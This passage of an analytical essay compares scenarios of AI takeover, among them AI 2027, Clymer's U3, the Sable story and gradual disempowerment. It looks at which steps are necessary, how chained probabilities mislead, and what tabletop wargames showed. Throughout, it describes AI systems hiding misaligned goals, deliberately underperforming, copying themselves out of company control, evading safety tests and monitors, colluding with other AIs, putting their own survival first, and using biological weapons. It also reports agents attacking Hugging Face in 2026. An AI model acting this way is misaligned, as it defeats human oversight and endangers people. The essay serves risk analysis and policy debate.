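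The distinction also matters for planning, because if a takeover doesn't automatically kill everyone, people can try to reduce the number of deaths even when they can't prevent the takeover. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts by weaker AIs could kill many people, for instance by starting a pandemic. Clean air and early detection of new diseases might save many lives in such a pandemic, even if they would not help against Consensus-1.

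## Which steps other accounts of AI takeover share

AI 2027 is one of several detailed accounts of how people could lose control of the world to AI. Comparing them is a rough test of which steps are necessary. If accounts with different assumptions all rely on a step, it is less likely to be replaceable or incidental than a step found only in AI 2027.

Comparing takeover stories is better at showing that a step is unnecessary than at proving that one is necessary. One believable story without a treaty shows that a takeover doesn't need a treaty, but a step can appear in every story just because the writers read each other's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a necessary step appears in every story and an unnecessary one in 30% of them. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a step is necessary should be about 97% sure after finding it in three independent stories. If all three writers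 took it from the same source, the stories count as one, and the figure is only 77%. Yudkowsky's arguments have influenced much of the writing on AI takeover, so the lower figure is probably closer.

### Three other routes

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" in February 2025, two months before AI 2027. In his story, an AI named U3 becomes far better at research than the company that trained it and hides goals the company never intended. It secretly copies itself outside the company's control and helps push America and China into war. It then releases biological weapons that kill most people. U3 waits much less time than Agent-5 before attacking, and it builds most of its industry afterward. It keeps a small number of survivors alive in enclosed habitats.

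*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the story of Sable, an AI that the company Galvanic runs on math problems for sixteen hours. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture, but holds back to avoid attention. Galvanic's safeguards, which worked on earlier models, fail to react because Sable has begun to think in a new way. Sable escapes and later causes a pandemic in several waves, which makes people depend on AI for treatments and for the work that the dead and sick can no longer do. Everyone dies once Sable no longer needs people.

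The YouTube channel AI in Context removed several parts of this story for a 40-minute video, and lists them in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers and thinks as one mind across 200,000 chips. In the video, it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, like current language models. The plot still works without the removed features, which suggests that they are incidental. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough. However, the plot may still have gaps that a real AI would have to fill.

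"Gradual Disempowerment" (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI plotting against them. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better, institutions can neglect people without harming themselves, and those that keep humans in charge fall behind their competitors. AI also produces a growing share of the culture that shapes what people want. Eventually people have too little influence to reverse the process.

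### A critique of the gradual route

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in gradual scenarios only ever makes things worse. When people lose their jobs or their say in government, they often organise, vote differently or fight, and he expects some of this to slow or redirect the spread of AI. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

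He also argues that people's responses to what they think AI will do can change what happens. Similarly, if enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that expectations of very powerful AI could cause before such AI exists.

Jedlička counts AI 2027 among the sudden takeover stories, but his objection applies to much of the scenario. During 2028 and 2029, people hand over the army and industry with almost no organised resistance, even though the public was hostile to OpenBrain in October 2027. This closely resembles gradual disempowerment, except that Agent-5 directs it.

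Expectations can also make a disaster more likely, as in the security dilemma between America and China. Jedlička shows that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, but he doesn't show that people would win the conflicts he predicts. He also judges that these scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as written, but that is true of almost any detailed story about the future.

### The steps side by side

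| Step | AI 2027 | Clymer | Yudkowsky and Soares | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Trust from institutions | Yes, from company, government and army | Mainly from its company | Company trusts its safeguards; later, people rely on AI | Yes, through gradual delegation |
| Superhuman persuasion | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
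| Arms race | Yes, between America and China | Yes, and it becomes a war | Companies compete in the background | Firms and states compete |
| Physical self-sufficiency | Before the attack | Mostly after the attack | After the pandemic | As machines replace workers |
| Deal between AIs | Yes | No | No | No |
| A biological attack | Kills almost everyone | Kills most people | Makes people depend on AI | No |
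| Extinction | Yes | No, the AI keeps some people | Yes | Possible |

All three stories about a scheming AI include hidden misalignment, but "Gradual Disempowerment" does not. Hidden misalignment therefore seems necessary for an AI to betray people, though people could lose control without being betrayed.

The deal between AIs is the step that the ending most clearly doesn't need. Besides AI 2027, it appears only in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of competing AIs, which borrowed the idea. U3 and Sable win without sharing power with another AI.

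Other accounts of AI takeover also involve biological weapons, but the AIs use them for different purposes. Consensus-1 uses them to kill nearly everyone at once, while Sable uses a pandemic to make itself indispensable. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman describes an AI that threatens people with biological weapons to deter them from attacking it. Only the first of these uses requires a weapon that can kill almost everyone.

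The book's website suggests two ways the world might be better prepared if the story started later: laboratories could check orders for dangerous DNA, and people could secure the internet so that an AI would have fewer places to hide code. Both measures would hinder Sable, but they would do much less against Consensus-1, which has its own laboratories and doesn't need to hide.

Every account in the table includes physical self-sufficiency, as does RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction, but the timing differs. Consensus-1 has robots before it attacks, while U3 and Sable attack earlier and still need people for some time afterwards. If an early attack is realistic, a shortage of robots protects people from extinction but not from a catastrophe that kills billions.

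### Why the story can be unlikely and the ending likely

Suppose that a story has seven steps and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the entire story is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21,

or 21%. Critics can fairly use this kind of calculation against anyone who expects AI 2027 to happen as written. But 21% is the chance of one exact story, and the same ending could follow from others.

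Now suppose every step has a backup. For example, if Agent-5 can't make a deal with DeepCent-2, it might defeat DeepCent-2 instead. If each backup works half the time that the original step fails, the chance that either the step or its backup works rises from 80% to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. The chance of the ending, which needs all seven steps, is then 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

An ending can be unlikely even when its steps have backups. If each step had only a 60% chance, the exact story would have about a 3% chance, and the same kind of backup would raise the chance of the ending to 21%.

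Multiplying can also mislead if someone uses each step's overall chance and ignores how the steps depend on one another. Imagine that in three quarters of possible futures the AI is far more capable than its overseers, and each step then has a 95% chance. In the other quarter it is only slightly more capable, and each step has a 35% chance. Averaged over both kinds of future, each step still has an 80% chance. But the chance of all seven is

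0.75 × 0.95⁷ + 0.25 × 0.35⁷ ≈ 0.52.

Nearly all of that 52% comes from futures with the much more capable AI. An AI that can fool its monitors can probably mislead generals too, so an AI that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next.

One step can also make another less likely. An arms race gives Agent-5 its weapons, but it also makes a war more likely, and a war could destroy the factories. If each of seven steps has an 80% overall chance and nothing else is known, the chance of all seven could be anything from 0 to 80%. It could be 0 because each step fails 20% of the time, and seven such failures could be spread out so that at least one occurs in every possible future.

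If a step has no alternative, extinction can't be more likely than that step. For example, if an AI has only a 20% chance of ever becoming self-sufficient, the chance of extinction by an AI that wants to survive is at most 20%, however many ways there are to win trust or build weapons.

### A chain with alternatives built in

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) includes a chain of this kind, with six conditions for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. One condition is that the AI either already knows enough or can learn the rest quickly.

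In an invented example, the AI has a 30% chance of already knowing enough and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of learning fast. Its chance of meeting the condition is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%. If a critic proved that fast learning was impossible, the chance would still be 30%.

Luuk argues that it is hard to learn quickly in the physical world because even a perfect scientist has to wait for experiments to finish. In his simulations, an AI that always chose the best available experiment needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were fast. The gap follows largely from his assumptions, since he made the slow tests take 100 times as long and didn't let intelligence shorten them. A clever AI might find quicker tests or run more of them at once.

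His argument is a good reason to doubt a takeover within two weeks. It is weaker against AI 2027, where the AIs have two and a half years and plenty of factories to experiment with.

In his simulations with fast tests, a superintelligence made progress 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary searcher. When some steps required slow authorisation, this advantage fell to 2.8 times, because waiting for approval took up most of the superintelligence's time. Officials in AI 2027 remove such delays when they waive the rules in the special economic zones.

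### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a chain of six premises in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
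| Building an aligned version is much harder than building a misaligned one that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This leads to humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His 5% is a different kind of number from the 21% above. He doesn't mention a treaty, a robot factory or a biological weapon in any of his premises, so each premise covers many possible stories. His estimates are also conditional, so they account for dependence between the premises if he has made them well.

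Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability. He thinks people who do this make three mistakes. They forget to update each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook other routes to the same result.

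In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplied to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so 50% is probably too low for the fifth.

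Knowing about the fallacy doesn't excuse anyone from examining the steps. Someone who gives every step 95% because the story seems coherent makes the opposite mistake, and readers can't tell from the calculation alone who is right.

A RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios for planning rather than to find the most precise probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, an official learns little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability.

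In the example with backups, if officials block the original version of one step, the chance of the ending falls from 48% to 27% (0.5 × 0.9⁶), because the backup still works half the time. If they block the backup too, the chance falls to zero. Preventing the US–China treaty, for instance, would achieve much less than keeping the power stations dependent on people.

### What happened in the tabletop exercises

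In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a role-playing exercise that the AI 2027 team ran. Unlike a written story, such an exercise can be repeated and take a different path each time. About a dozen people played roles including the President, his chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI advanced at the same speed as in AI 2027.

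Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival before doing what was right for humanity. He says his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

Two versions of the exercise had opposite results. In one, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, while the other players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power to bargain with and couldn't persuade even partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. That game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

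In the game that China lost, as in AI 2027, the AI became an adviser to everyone who mattered and exploited their conflicts, and American safety tests missed its desire for power because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. But missiles destroyed data centres, which never happens in the race ending.

Other games departed further from the story. In one, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build superintelligences because they didn't think they could control them. In AI 2027, Agent-4 solves this problem within weeks, and the rest of the ending depends on its success. In another game, an AI with good values held back its abilities to make the transition smoother, and the other players took this as a sign of treachery.

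Human players may also miss moves that a real AI would find. A reader of AI 2027 asked why Agent-4, once caught, doesn't arrange for a competitor to steal it. Nobody had yet tried that in the AI 2027 wargames, but Agent-4 does something similar in the 2026 scenario.

These games can't measure how likely a takeover is. Dice rolls determine the AI's values, the facilitator sets the pace, and people are more likely to retell a strange game than a dull one. The games are more useful as evidence about how officials might react. The contrast between the American and Chinese versions suggests that it matters a great deal whether the country with the most computing power is worried.

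### Is the race ending the realistic one?

In "Thoughts on AI 2027" (2025), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the race ending more realistic than the slowdown ending. There is a good case for this, because the race ending mostly requires people to continue what they are already doing, while the slowdown ending requires a divided committee to act on inconclusive evidence, a few months to be enough to solve the unsolved problem of alignment, and China to stay far enough behind.

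AI 2027 describes two endings, but others are possible. AI research could slow down, an early accident could frighten governments, or a company could build an AI that is only partly misaligned. So even if the slowdown ending is far-fetched, the race ending isn't necessarily likely. The case for takeover is also stronger than the case for extinction.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the whole chain of events. He compares AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the record of 2023 to 2025. He argues that nobody had observed an AI that kept improving itself without human help, pursued a strategy of its own or was misaligned in a way that people couldn't fix. He adds that humans had devised every major new design, and that performance rose as companies bought more computing power, without any sudden acceleration. He thinks a scenario that depends on several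 things nobody has seen should influence policy far less than job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

The steps in the race ending from November 2027 onwards depend on argument rather than direct evidence, because no superintelligence has ever negotiated a treaty or run an army.

El Louadi's evidence against the earlier steps is weaker. For example, he points out that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with a maximum score of 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. There was also no intelligence explosion before AIs could do research, but people who predict one wouldn't have expected it that early.

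He treats flattery as a sign that models defer to people instead of pursuing goals of their own. In AI 2027, however, Agent-4 becomes misaligned partly by learning to please the people and systems that grade it. His record also ends before July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, following a plan that nobody had given them.

El Louadi also writes that both works claim near-certain disaster within a decade. AI 2027 doesn't claim this, since it has a second ending and its authors disagree about dates. His worry about concentrated power has more in common with AI 2027 than he suggests, because Agent-5 can capture a government quickly only if a few companies hold most of the computing power.

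### Whether institutions would keep control

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will transform society but expect this to take decades, as electrification did. Factory owners took almost 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Organisations are especially slow to adopt technology where mistakes are dangerous, because they want evidence that a system works before relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very intelligent AI can only do what people have given it the access to do. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

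This is a serious challenge to AI 2027 because Agent-5 depends on permission at almost every step. Within about a year, it needs approval from procurement offices, safety inspectors, unions, insurers and military commanders, and for many of them the job is largely to refuse requests.

Delay would help even if nobody was particularly alert. If officials had a 10% chance each year of discovering and stopping the plot (an invented figure), they would have about a 23% chance of doing so within two and a half years and about an 88% chance within 20 years.

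Evidence from the Pentagon supports both sides. Its staff adopted GenAI.mil much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but using a chatbot is very different from giving it command of a weapon.

Agent-5 might also speed up its own adoption. The owners of early electric factories had to work out the new layouts themselves, but Agent-5 can redesign the factory, train the workers and write the safety case. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people would still have to test and approve all of this. That would be true as long as institutions insisted on it, but in AI 2027 they stop insisting because of the arms race.

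In "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", a joint article from November 2025, both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do almost everything people can, and that an AI with those abilities would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon such an AI could exist, and whether institutions would have had enough practice at controlling weaker systems by then.
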